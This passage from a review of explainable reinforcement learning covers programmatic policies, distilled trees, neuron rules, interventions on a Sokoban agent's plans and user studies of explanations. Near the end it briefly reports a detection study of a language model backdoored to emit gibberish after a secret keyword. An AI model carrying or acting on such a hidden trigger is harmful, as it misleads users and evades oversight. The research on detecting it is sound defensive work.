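The crashes on unfamiliar tracks became a common argument for programs. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs coped with new tracks because they drove more slowly. The researchers trained new networks with half the usual reward for forward speed. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to finish laps on the easier track, and 76% of these also finished on one of its test tracks and 69% on the other. On the harder track, only four of 15 networks learned to finish, but all four also completed both of its test tracks.

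Speed may not be the full explanation, because on the harder training track the new networks averaged 2:24 a lap, faster than the program's 2:38, and still coped with unfamiliar tracks. But the result shows that a policy need not be a program to generalise in this simulator. Training the networks remains difficult, since most of them never learned to finish a lap.

Rajabpour and colleagues found something similar in Karel, a grid world in which a robot moves around and handles markers. The programs could check only the robot's immediate surroundings, while earlier networks received the whole grid or used a complicated form of memory. The researchers gave a plain network the same limited view as the programs, plus the robot's last action. After training on small grids, this network scored perfectly on 100 by 100 grids in four of the five tasks, compared with two for the programs.

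In a parking task, two of 30 programs each solved all 100 test cases and none of 15 networks did, but the average success rate was 16% for the programs and 18% for the networks.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on tasks that need a data structure such as a queue. They designed a maze with few walls and used a language model to search for Python programs. The search found breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, which solved mazes of any size, while a network with memory scored about 0.1 out of 1. This result comes from a single run of the program search. Breadth-first search also assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, which a walking robot could not do.

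### Reward, size and readability

A program fitted to a policy network can do well on one measure of success without doing well on others. *MoËT* (2019) distinguishes the reward an imitator earns from its fidelity, which is how closely its policy matches the teacher's. Reward matters most if the program will replace the network, but a program used to understand the network needs fidelity.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose two measures of how easily a person can follow a policy, neither of which requires human participants. They rewrite every policy as plain Python, with all operations in sequence, and measure how long the program takes to compute one action and how many bytes it occupies. The time stands in for the effort of working out a decision by hand, and the size for the effort of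 reading the whole policy.

They applied these measures to about 40,000 policies that imitate existing networks. The policies included linear formulas, decision trees, trees that test weighted sums, and small neural networks. Ordinary trees were quick to run because each decision follows only one path, but a small neural network could take up less space. A small network offered the best balance of reward and simplicity in LunarLander, while a tree did in Pong.

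The imitators nearly always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, but on average they did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. The number of values in the state was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. Fairly simple policies solved Pong (20 values) and HalfCheetah (17), but no imitator solved Seaquest (180). The choice of language can also limit performance. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that if the best strategy needs loops and the language has none, its search may settle on a readable but inferior program.

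Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures, running time and size in bytes, agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models with equations. This reasonably supports using the measures to compare many policies. But they can't show whether the features mean anything to the reader, and a long tree that uses familiar quantities may be clearer than a short one that uses obscure ones.

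In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) accept that their measure, the number of leaves, has the same limitation. They trained trees with up to 1,024 leaves to imitate existing networks. The table gives average rewards for four of their ten tasks.

| Task | Original network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
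| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Ringer and Tokic then shortened the trees by cutting the branches that the agent used least. After each cut they ran the policy again and kept the cut only if the reward stayed high enough. In a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power, the average reward was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 137.9 with 116, and 206.4 with 32. Results varied so much between runs that small differences mean little, but the 32-leaf tree, which is short enough to read, kept most of the reward.

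This procedure preserves the reward but not necessarily the network's behavior. A cut that changes many actions is acceptable if the new actions work as well, so the short tree may solve the task differently from the network. The LunarLander tree in the table already differed from the network before any pruning, since it earned far more. The HalfCheetah tree earns 5,023, well above the 3,000 that Kohler and colleagues count as solving the task, but this is little more than half of what the network earns, so a person who studied the tree would be studying a different policy.

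## Whether an explanation describes the network or only its behaviour

An explanation can correctly describe what an agent does but be wrong about how its network does it. The three approaches make different kinds of claims, so different evidence would count against each.

| Approach | What it explains | What it needs | What it produces | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | where a bad choice costs most | action values, a simulator | short clips | a bad choice in a selected state costs little |
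| Abstract Policy Graph | what the agent does next | transitions, state values, binary features | a Markov chain | the agent moves between groups at different rates |
| Heat map | which parts of an image affect an output | outputs or gradients | a score per pixel or object | changing a highlighted object has no effect |
| Shapley values | how much each feature contributes | outputs for many sets of known features | a score per feature | revealing the feature has a different average effect |
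| Neuron rules | what one neuron responds to | neuron responses, state features | tests joined by "and" | the neuron responds differently in a state that passes the tests |
| Imitating program | which action the agent takes | recorded states and actions | a tree or program | the agent and the program act differently |

Only the neuron rules refer to anything inside the network. The other explanations depend on what the agent does or on what its policy and value functions return.

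### Two networks with the same outputs

To act correctly in the production task, a network has to detect when the agent holds both item 3 and item 4. It can do this with a single neuron,

relu(x₃ + x₄ − 1),

or by subtracting one neuron's response from another's:

relu(x₄) − relu(x₄ − x₃).

| Items held | relu(x₃ + x₄ − 1) | relu(x₄) | relu(x₄ − x₃) | Difference of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
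| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| item 3 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| item 4 only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either detector can be part of an optimal policy with two neurons. Network A, from the previous section, scores item 1 by relu(x₃ + x₄ − 1), item 3 by relu(x₄ − x₃), and items 2 and 4 by the constants 0 and ½. Network B replaces the neuron relu(x₃ + x₄ − 1) with relu(x₄) and scores item 1 by the difference in the last column. The networks are otherwise identical, and they give the same four scores in all eight states.

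Any explanation computed from those scores is therefore the same for both networks. Such explanations include Shapley values, heat maps that remove one item at a time, and trees that imitate the agent's actions. The neuron rules differ, because network A has a neuron for "items 3 and 4 held" where network B has one for "item 4 held". Both also have a neuron for "item 4 held, item 3 missing".

This difference matters to an engineer who wants to shrink the network by fixing one neuron's response at 0, because she can't predict the effect from the intact network's outputs.

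| Neuron fixed at 0 | Its rule | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| relu(x₃ + x₄ − 1) in A | items 3 and 4 held | with both items, the agent tries to make item 4 |
| relu(x₄) in B | item 4 held | with both items, the agent tries to make item 4 |
| relu(x₄ − x₃) in A | item 4 held, item 3 missing | with item 4 only, the agent tries to make item 4 |
| relu(x₄ − x₃) in B | item 4 held, item 3 missing | with item 4 only, the agent tries to make item 1 |

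The example also shows that a description of the mechanism has to include the outgoing weights as well as the rules. The neurons in the first two rows have different rules, but removing either one has the same effect. The neurons in the last two rows have the same rule, but removing each one has a different effect, because in B the neuron also lowers the score for item 1.

A supervisor who only wants to predict the agent's actions doesn't need any of this, because the intact networks always act alike. She could add that training starts from random weights, so another run might produce B instead of A, and a rule for one neuron would then describe a chance result of training.

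Training several networks and comparing them can test how far this is true. Jiang and colleagues found similar neurons in two LunarLander agents trained with different algorithms, but they give no measure of the similarity. Better evidence comes from the Sokoban agents described below, because the same kinds of internal parts appeared in five separately trained networks.

Gradients can differ between A and B even though the outputs agree. In state 0011, the gradient of A's score for item 1 is 1 for both item 3 and item 4. In B it is 0 for item 3 and 1 for item 4, if relu's slope at its bend is taken to be 0, as it usually is in software. The two formulas agree when the digits are 0 or 1, but they can differ in between. If both digits were ½, A's score would be 0 and B's would be ½. The agent never holds half an item, so the difference in gradients comes from inputs that never occur.

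Nor would matching gradients prove that two networks have the same neurons. For all inputs of 0 or more, A's detector gives the same result as

relu(1 − x₃ − x₄) + relu(x₃ + x₄ + 1) − 2.

These two formulas also have the same gradients, except at the bend. But in the second formula, one neuron responds only when the agent holds neither item, and the other responds more strongly as the agent holds more items.

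### From a matching rule to a cause

If an agent uses Q to choose its actions, a summary based on Q is faithful to the network even where Q is wrong about the task, because the agent acts on those errors.

This defence fails if the values come from a separate network. A policy could play the production task perfectly while its value network, which has no part in choosing actions, wrongly returns −2 instead of −3 or −1 in all four states where the agent makes item 4. APG Gen would then keep these states in one group at any threshold. The graph would show the agent choosing at random between item 3 and item 1 after making item 4, solely because of the value network's error.

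Neuron rules come from the policy network itself, but a rule that fits a neuron only correlates with its activation. Suppose we add a third neuron, relu(x₂), to network A and set its outgoing weights to zero. The rule "item 2 held" describes this neuron perfectly, and the neuron would do well on Wang and colleagues' measures of disentanglement, but it can't affect any action.

To show that a neuron matters, one has to change its response while keeping the state the same, and see whether the action changes. The Blackjack experiments changed the cards instead. Wang and colleagues removed neurons from their driving policy and showed that the car needed some of them, but not that those neurons do what their rules suggest.

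A stricter test is to set the neuron to the value it would have if its rule were true. In state 0000, network A makes item 4. If we set relu(x₄ − x₃) to 1, the score for item 3 rises to 1 and the agent tries to make item 3, as it would if it held item 4. The rule predicts this mistake, and a neuron that merely correlates with the rule would not cause it.

Such changes can create combinations of responses that never occur in normal operation, much as blurring part of a game screen can create an impossible image. In network A, for example, a change could make both neurons respond at once, which they never normally do. The network's behaviour in such a case may be poor evidence of how it usually works.

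### Changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

Some of the most detailed experiments of this kind use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has no explicit model of the game but seems to plan ahead. It solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before moving, which gives its network more time to compute. Learned rules of thumb might produce the same improvement, so the researchers looked inside the network.

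The network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of neurons with one neuron for every square of the 8 by 8 board. The researchers trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict two things from the 32 responses at a square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
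- the direction in which it will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

The answers depend on what the agent does later in the game. The probes predicted these answers far better than similar classifiers did when they saw only the board.

The arrows the probes predict usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the agent appears to start with an obvious route, find it blocked and switch to a longer one. The predictions also improve while the agent waits, as one would expect if it were still planning.

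So far this is a correlation. To test for a cause, Bush and colleagues made 25 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 25 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. They reflected and rotated these to get 200 levels of each kind. The agent normally takes the short route.

A probe has a list of 32 weights for each possible answer. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the network's responses at squares on the short route, and the weights for a direction to its responses at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random numbers of about the same overall size.

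| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked much better than random numbers in every case. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to fill in the rest itself. This is strong evidence that the responses are part of a plan and don't merely accompany one. But the random numbers also succeeded about 30% of the time in most columns, with very large differences between the five sets, so some of the successes may come from disturbing the short route rather than from giving the agent a new plan.

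Bush and colleagues deliberately avoided heat maps, because reading them can be subjective, and example clips, because these don't study the network's internals.

### How the agent builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network of the same design, trained on 10 by 10 boards. They found that many channels can be read directly, without probes. In a channel for "right", a high response at a square means that a box, or the agent, will move right from there. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as path channels, which hold the plan. They found no clear meaning for 21 of the others.

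Some path channels store moves for the near future and others store later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move until the first is over. A decision tree limited to three tests of the current positions could hardly describe such a neuron.

To check the labels, the researchers erased the channels' memory by setting each channel's previous value to zero at every step and recomputing its response from the current board. This keeps the response closer to its normal range than switching the channel off. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

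They also tried to make the agent take a different action by changing the responses, in 10,000 recorded steps.

| What they changed | Successful changes |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass on the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Channels for box movement | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent movement | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that a probe predicts moves partly from channels that correlate with the plan but don't cause the move. Their figures for agent movement support this. The evidence for box movement is weaker, because the two figures differ by only 3.8 points and have uncertainties of 2.1 and 2.5 points. Scores for agent movement are generally lower because the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude the other cases. These figures can't be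 compared with those of Bush and colleagues, because one study counts single actions and the other counts whole levels.

Some of the weights between channels extend the planned path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative responses, which spread back along a path and erase it. When the channels for two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains active. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

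They also used this account to improve the agent. On a much larger board, paths tend to fade before they are complete. Strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 by 40 level. This is only one level, but no one could have worked out which weights to change from an explanation based on inputs and outputs.

The study also shows how a value-based explanation can fit an agent's behaviour but misdescribe the mechanism. The Sokoban agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target sooner. It is plausible that the agent does so to lose less reward, since it loses 0.1 points with each step, but the responses in the path channels don't become weaker as a path gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues used this difference in timing to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. They suggest that the network computes its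 value estimate separately, by counting the active squares in the path channels.

They describe one network in detail and report that the main parts of its mechanism also appear in four others. This partly answers the objection that explanations of a network's internals only describe accidents of training. However, all five networks share a design that gives each channel a grid of neurons, which makes it easy to store a plan as a map. A network with a different design might plan differently.

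### Networks with a known design

Nobody can give the correct explanation of a trained network in advance. A network with weights chosen by design is easier to check. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, explains how to write rules as neurons. If a feature f is a whole number, two neurons can test whether it has reached a threshold c:

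relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c) = 1 if f ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

A neuron in the next layer can join m such tests with "and":

relu(g₁ + … + gₘ − (m − 1)).

With two tests, this is the neuron relu(x₃ + x₄ − 1). In principle, one could write any logic program into a network this way and check whether a rule-extraction method recovers it.

Language models have recently become able to write such networks. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, asked GPT-6 Astra for the weights of a network that plays a small version of Breakout. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. The researchers then gave the weights to Astra and another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate the network into a Python program. Both models had the rules of the game and could analyse the weights, but were told not to run the network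 or simulate the game.

Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, but that alone shows only that they imitate the network well. Both models also described the neurons in the same way, and their description matched the design Astra gave when it wrote the network, which is better evidence that the programs reflect how the network works. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks; two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

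The method also worked on networks that performed badly. Three such networks scored 336, 14 and 1, compared with about 500 for Astra's network, and the programs extracted from them reproduced every move, including the mistakes. An imitating program that searches for high reward may not reproduce these mistakes. One such program finished races in which the original network crashed.

Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote Breakout networks that follow similar plans and behave similarly but are wired differently. In Astra's network, the neurons that make the decision have such large weights that they are always fully on or off, so its program is correct even for impossible boards. The weights in Claude Opus 5.5's network are much smaller, and its rules are exact only for boards that can occur in a game.

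### Whether such tests carry over to trained networks

A method that succeeds on a written network may fail on a trained one. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra's Breakout network uses about 4% of its weights, and that these have a typical size of 10. A trained network uses nearly all of its weights, and their typical size is 0.08.

They also trained networks on three new games and asked Astra what each network does. It worked out where things are on the board in every run but missed most of the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, the agent hits a mole by standing still, but Astra described it as collecting moles by stepping on them. A person can also see the layout in a simple heat map of the first layer's weights, because weights from squares where nothing ever appears receive no training and stay small. The map shows where objects appeared during training, but not how the network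 responds to them.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) gives more reasons for caution. Language models read the source code of 20 unpublished families of games and wrote networks to play them. When the models could choose the design, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls the resulting networks programs in network form.

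A separate test compared trained and written networks that shared the same design, with 57,289 parameters. Changing how the game looked lowered the trained networks' success rates by 34 to 79 percentage points, even on levels they had trained on, but lowered the written networks' rates by at most 8. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the writers saw the games' code and training used only a few levels. A single update by PPO, a standard training algorithm, removed most of the written networks' success, and so did random noise of the same size.

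Hand-written networks are therefore most useful for ruling methods out. A method that can't find a plan written into a few hundred clean weights is unlikely to find one in a trained network, while success on a hand-written network is weaker evidence that the method will work on a trained one.

Gross proves things about behaviour without interpreting any neurons. A program called Storm follows a policy through every state it can reach and computes the probability that the policy meets a stated requirement. Reordering the neurons or rescaling their weights can't affect the result as long as the outputs stay the same.

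Agreement in most states is a poor measure of whether two policies are alike, as one of his tasks shows. A taxi has to complete two jobs and must never carry a passenger when it has fewer than 4 units of fuel. One network took an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states but met the requirement with probability 1, because its mistakes were in states that didn't matter. After a language model corrected the weights, it took an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. A program that imitates a network but differs from it in 1.6% of the states could be just as misleading.

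Networks with identical results on one task can also differ on the next. Six networks for the taxi completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross added a third job, four of them completed it with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0.

Gross proposes combining such proofs with neuron rules but hasn't yet done so. One would disable a neuron that supposedly sends the taxi to refuel, then check the requirement again. If the requirement now fails, the neuron is necessary for meeting it. Disabling relu(x₄ − x₃) stops the agent in both networks A and B, but for different reasons. This suggests checking more than whether the agent finishes, since that alone would not distinguish the two cases.

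### How large the agents have been

Studies measure the size of an agent in different ways, so the table lists a demanding test for each approach and not a ranking.

| Approach | A demanding test |
|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS and similar summaries | neural networks that steer through highway traffic; the original HIGHLIGHTS agents used only seven features |
| Abstract Policy Graphs | 2³⁰ states, with exact values and binary features |
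| Heat maps | robot policies that take images and written instructions |
| Shapley values | 16 features exactly; 36 features and at least 280 billion states with estimates |
| Neuron rules | 64 neurons in a layer (Jiang and colleagues); 128 after merging them into ten components (Wang and colleagues) |
| Exact tree of a network | six hidden neurons |
| Changing internal plans | 96 channels on a 10 by 10 board, or 9,600 responses (Taufeeque and colleagues) |
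| Translating a written network into code | 20,486 weights, of which 815 are not zero (Goworek and colleagues) |
| Imitating programs | simulated robots and Atari games; none solved Seaquest, with 180 values in its state |

Methods that use only inputs and outputs have an advantage on larger networks, which make each query slower but don't make the explanation longer. These methods become harder to use as the number of features or states grows. Methods that look inside the network may need a separate description for every additional neuron. The Sokoban network was manageable because each channel does the same thing at every square, so 96 labels cover 9,600 responses.

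Taufeeque and colleagues believe that theirs is the most detailed account so far of a network of this complexity. Researchers have studied the internals of much larger language models, but the algorithms they explain are simpler, and some of the explanations hold only for particular inputs. Reading weights directly has also been tried on larger networks, with limited results. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two language models with 190 million parameters each, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra identified the altered model in 10 of 10 runs when that model had seen the harmful examples throughout its training, but it never found the keyword.

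## Whether explanations help people judge an agent

Researchers disagree about whether to judge an explanation by its truth or by what people can do with it. Atrey and colleagues focus on truth, objecting that claims based on heat maps are often subjective and impossible to test. Lage and colleagues argue that making models interpretable is worth the effort only if it helps people with the task they needed an explanation for.

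Either standard alone would let some bad explanations pass. The exact tree of a network with 64 hidden neurons is true in every state, but it is far too large to read. A false explanation can also predict most actions correctly. A supervisor who believes that the agent in the production task always makes the highest-numbered item it lacks will be right about its action in seven of the eight states. In the eighth, 0011, she will expect it to make item 2, which would be the one serious mistake in the task, and she will take over from an agent that was about to finish. She would do well on a test of prediction but badly on a test of when to intervene.

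### What participants have to do

Most user studies give people one of the following tasks.

| Task | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Choose the better of two agents | the agent with the higher score |
| Predict the next action | the action the agent takes |
| Describe the agent's strategy or what it attends to | an answer key written by the researchers |
| Rank the agent's priorities | the order of its preferences, usually known from the rewards used in training |
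| Decide when to take over | the situations in which the agent does badly |

The third task is the hardest to score, because nobody has direct access to an agent's reasons. Many studies also ask people whether they found an explanation satisfying, but this is a poor substitute for testing them. Lage and colleagues cite research on clinical software in which very detailed explanations increased users' trust in the software but also made them rely on it too much.

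### Clips with and without heat maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether choosing which clips to show or adding heat maps helps people more in understanding an agent. They trained three neural networks to play the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man. One learned from the ordinary score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

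The 133 participants, recruited online, saw five clips of each agent. Half saw clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the rest saw clips drawn at random. Half of each group also saw a green heat map over the picture. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the value of the chosen action among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total the same, until every pixel has a share.

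The researchers measured a state's importance by the difference in value between its best and second-best actions. They chose this measure because two of the three agents largely avoided some of the game's nine actions, so the values of those actions could be arbitrarily low.

Participants chose which agent was better in each of three pairs. They also described each agent's strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to that strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones.

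| Summary | Better agent chosen | Score for objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random clips with maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps | 71% | 2.55 |

The choice of clips had a large effect. Without maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved both the choice of agent (p = 0.014) and the object score (p = 0.008). With maps, it significantly improved only the object score. People who saw random clips without maps did little better than chance at choosing the agent.

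None of the improvements from adding maps was significant; the rise from 54% to 65% came closest (p = 0.062). With random clips, the maps may have made people worse at picking the important objects. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps helped, and the p-value of 0.965 for this comparison implies a p-value of about 0.035 for a test of whether maps did harm. However, this is one of many comparisons, so the result could be due to chance.

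Written descriptions of the agents' strategies scored somewhat higher when maps accompanied the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, at 2.13 points compared with 1.50 (p = 0.088). People with maps more often wrote that the agent attended to the area around Pacman, while people with well-chosen clips more often identified the agent's goal. The comments about the area around Pacman show that people could read the maps, but they show an understanding of the agent only if the maps are right. Huber and colleagues found that their maps depended on what the network had learned but barely changed with the action being explained.

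Fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the maps. In pilot studies, some people preferred an agent whose attention was spread over the screen because they thought it took more into account, when it had not yet learned what was important. Participants with training in AI seemed to get more from the maps, but only 17 of them did the comparison task.

Iyer and colleagues tested object maps, with a similar result. People could match the maps to the corresponding game situations, but the maps did not help them predict the agent's moves.

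### Splitting a value by kind of reward

An action value shows how much the agent expects to gain but not what it expects to gain it from. Reward decomposition splits the value into parts, one for each kind of reward. If the reward is a sum over kinds c, so is the action value:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

The agent learns every Q_c during training and takes the action whose Q_c values have the highest sum. A person sees each action's Q_c values as a row of bars.

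In the production task, every reward is a penalty for one step, and we can split these penalties by what the agent did in that step. These are the parts for state 0011.

| Action | Making item 2 | Making item 3 | Making item 4 | No effect | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make item 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make item 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Make item 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Make item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

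HIGHLIGHTS would select this state because of the −4. Reward decomposition breaks that number into the steps the agent would spend: one on item 2, then one on replacing item 3 and two on making item 4 twice. It doesn't show which features of the state led the network to these estimates, so it complements feature importance.

The agent uses the parts to select its action, which is a good reason to trust them as a description of the agent. Whether they also describe what will happen depends on how the agent learns them. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, update each part individually. If each part is then calculated as if the agent's later actions will suit that part's own kind of reward, the parts can be inconsistent with one another. In the table, the part for item 4 would be calculated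 as if the agent never makes another item 4, and the part for item 3 as if it never makes another item 3. Making item 2 would then get a total of −1 and look no worse than an action without effect.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared reward bars with heat maps in a laboratory study of 124 students who had never taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. It learned six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to its own side's cities. The heat maps showed how the predicted rewards would change if, for example, an object had less health or belonged to the other side.

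One group saw the bars, one the maps, one both, and one neither. Participants predicted each attack before seeing the agent's choice and its explanation, so an explanation could help only with later decisions. At the end, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both kinds of explanation, bars and maps, gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Seeing only one kind did not produce a significant improvement. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, only the advantage of seeing bars was significant (p = 0.012, compared with p = 0.086 for maps).

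The bars also exposed a fault in the agent, which expected heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked an enemy. It had sometimes attacked at random during training, and its values still included the penalties for such accidents, although it no longer made random moves. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. The evidence for maps is weaker. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen maps, but about half of all participants had seen them, so this could easily be chance.

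Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. When the agent chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group did better than guessing. At three decision points, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and the people with neither were the most accurate. Those with neither often applied a simple rule, such as "it attacks the enemy with the lowest health", which happened to be right. Those with both tried to account for everything they had seen, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

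The results favor showing every explanation if judged by people's descriptions alone, but showing none if judged only by those three predictions. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they want one.

### Ranking what an agent cares about

Septon and colleagues combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS in two online studies, one with highway driving (127 participants after screening) and one with Ms. Pac-Man (159). They trained agents with different priorities. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants judged which one the agent valued more, or whether it valued both equally.

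People who saw reward bars did better in both studies, whether the states were selected by HIGHLIGHTS or at random (p below 0.02 for driving and below 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS did significantly better than random selection only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only when people saw no bars (p = 0.002).

The combination may help when two priorities are close. For the driver described above, people who saw both were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars with random states and 26% for HIGHLIGHTS clips alone. But for a Ms. Pac-Man agent that only slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills, the best group was right 31% of the time, about the same as guessing among three answers.

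Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored reward bars, since the bars come close to displaying the answer. In Ms. Pac-Man, each pill earns little, but there are so many that an agent may still give them the highest priority. The researchers therefore determined each agent's preferences from its actions and its action values, which the bars also display. The driving study is better evidence because its answers came from the rewards the researchers had set.

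The people shown bars also saw one still picture of each situation, while the others saw a short video. Huber and colleagues' participants had found heat maps hard to follow in video, so the difference between bars and maps may be partly due to showing one in still pictures and the other in video.

Although the bars improved people's answers, they did not make people clearly more confident or more satisfied than the clips did.

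### How well people can use rules

Short rules look readable, and researchers usually support this claim by counting rules, tests or leaves. User studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues, among others, look for substitutes.

Wang and colleagues rely on experiments with invented aliens that show which kinds of complexity slow people down. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online for these experiments and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. The rule sets had 2 to 10 lines and up to five newly defined concepts.

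| Change to the rules | Effect on the time for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more new concept | about 6 seconds longer |
| One more line | about 1 second longer |
| One more term in a rule's outcome | about 2 seconds longer |
| One more repetition of each condition | no significant effect |

People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a rule spelled out a concept than when a separate line gave it a name. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they suspect that harder rules therefore slowed people down instead of making them less accurate. Someone who has to take over from a robot may not have that extra time, while an auditor usually does. The hardest question was whether changing one input would alter the result. People took longer to answer it than to make a simple prediction, and they made more mistakes.

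These findings support preferring fewer rules, but they apply only partly to neuron rules. Wang and colleagues count conditions, whereas Lage and colleagues lengthened the outcomes, because readers can skim conditions quickly. The conditions Lage and colleagues used were also familiar words such as "rainy", not thresholds on joint angles. Most importantly, an alien's rule leads directly to a recommendation, whereas a reader of neuron rules would have to combine several neurons' responses, using the network's weights, to predict the action.

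The alien experiments also can't test whether a rule is true, because participants only had to apply the rules they received. The paths that Wang and colleagues infer from neuron responses are often false, and a short false rule may mislead people faster than a long one.

Path length can be misleading even when the tree is correct. *No silver bullet* (2023) argues that explanations read directly from interpretable models can contain any number of unnecessary conditions. Suppose a tree for the production task tests item 3 before item 4. In state 0000, the path to "make item 4" is "item 3 absent and item 4 absent", although the absence of item 4 is enough. A program can efficiently find and remove such conditions for decision trees, but a person reading the path may think that both absences matter.

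*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to a substantial test of symbolic explanations. It combines a decision tree of the policy with a chain of causes. The design came from 240 explanations that people wrote, most of which mentioned a later action that the present one makes possible. In the production task, such an explanation might be "it makes item 4 so that it can make item 3". In a study with 90 participants, these explanations scored better than two earlier kinds on measures of prediction and satisfaction. This evidence supports only rules that describe actions and their consequences, and doesn't extend to rules that describe neurons.

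There is little evidence on neuron rules beyond Wang and colleagues' small steering experiment. There appears to be no user study from 2025 or 2026 of symbolic or neuron-level explanations of policies, though one may have been missed.

A suitable test of neuron rules would be to have people predict what happens when someone disables a neuron. Having them predict the agent's next action would be unsuitable, because a tree fitted to the agent's actions shows that more directly. In the driving network, participants could try to identify which three of the eight neurons the car can do without. One group would see the correct rules, another the same rules assigned to the wrong neurons, and a third no rules. If the first group did no better than the second, the rules would not be helping, even if people found them readable.
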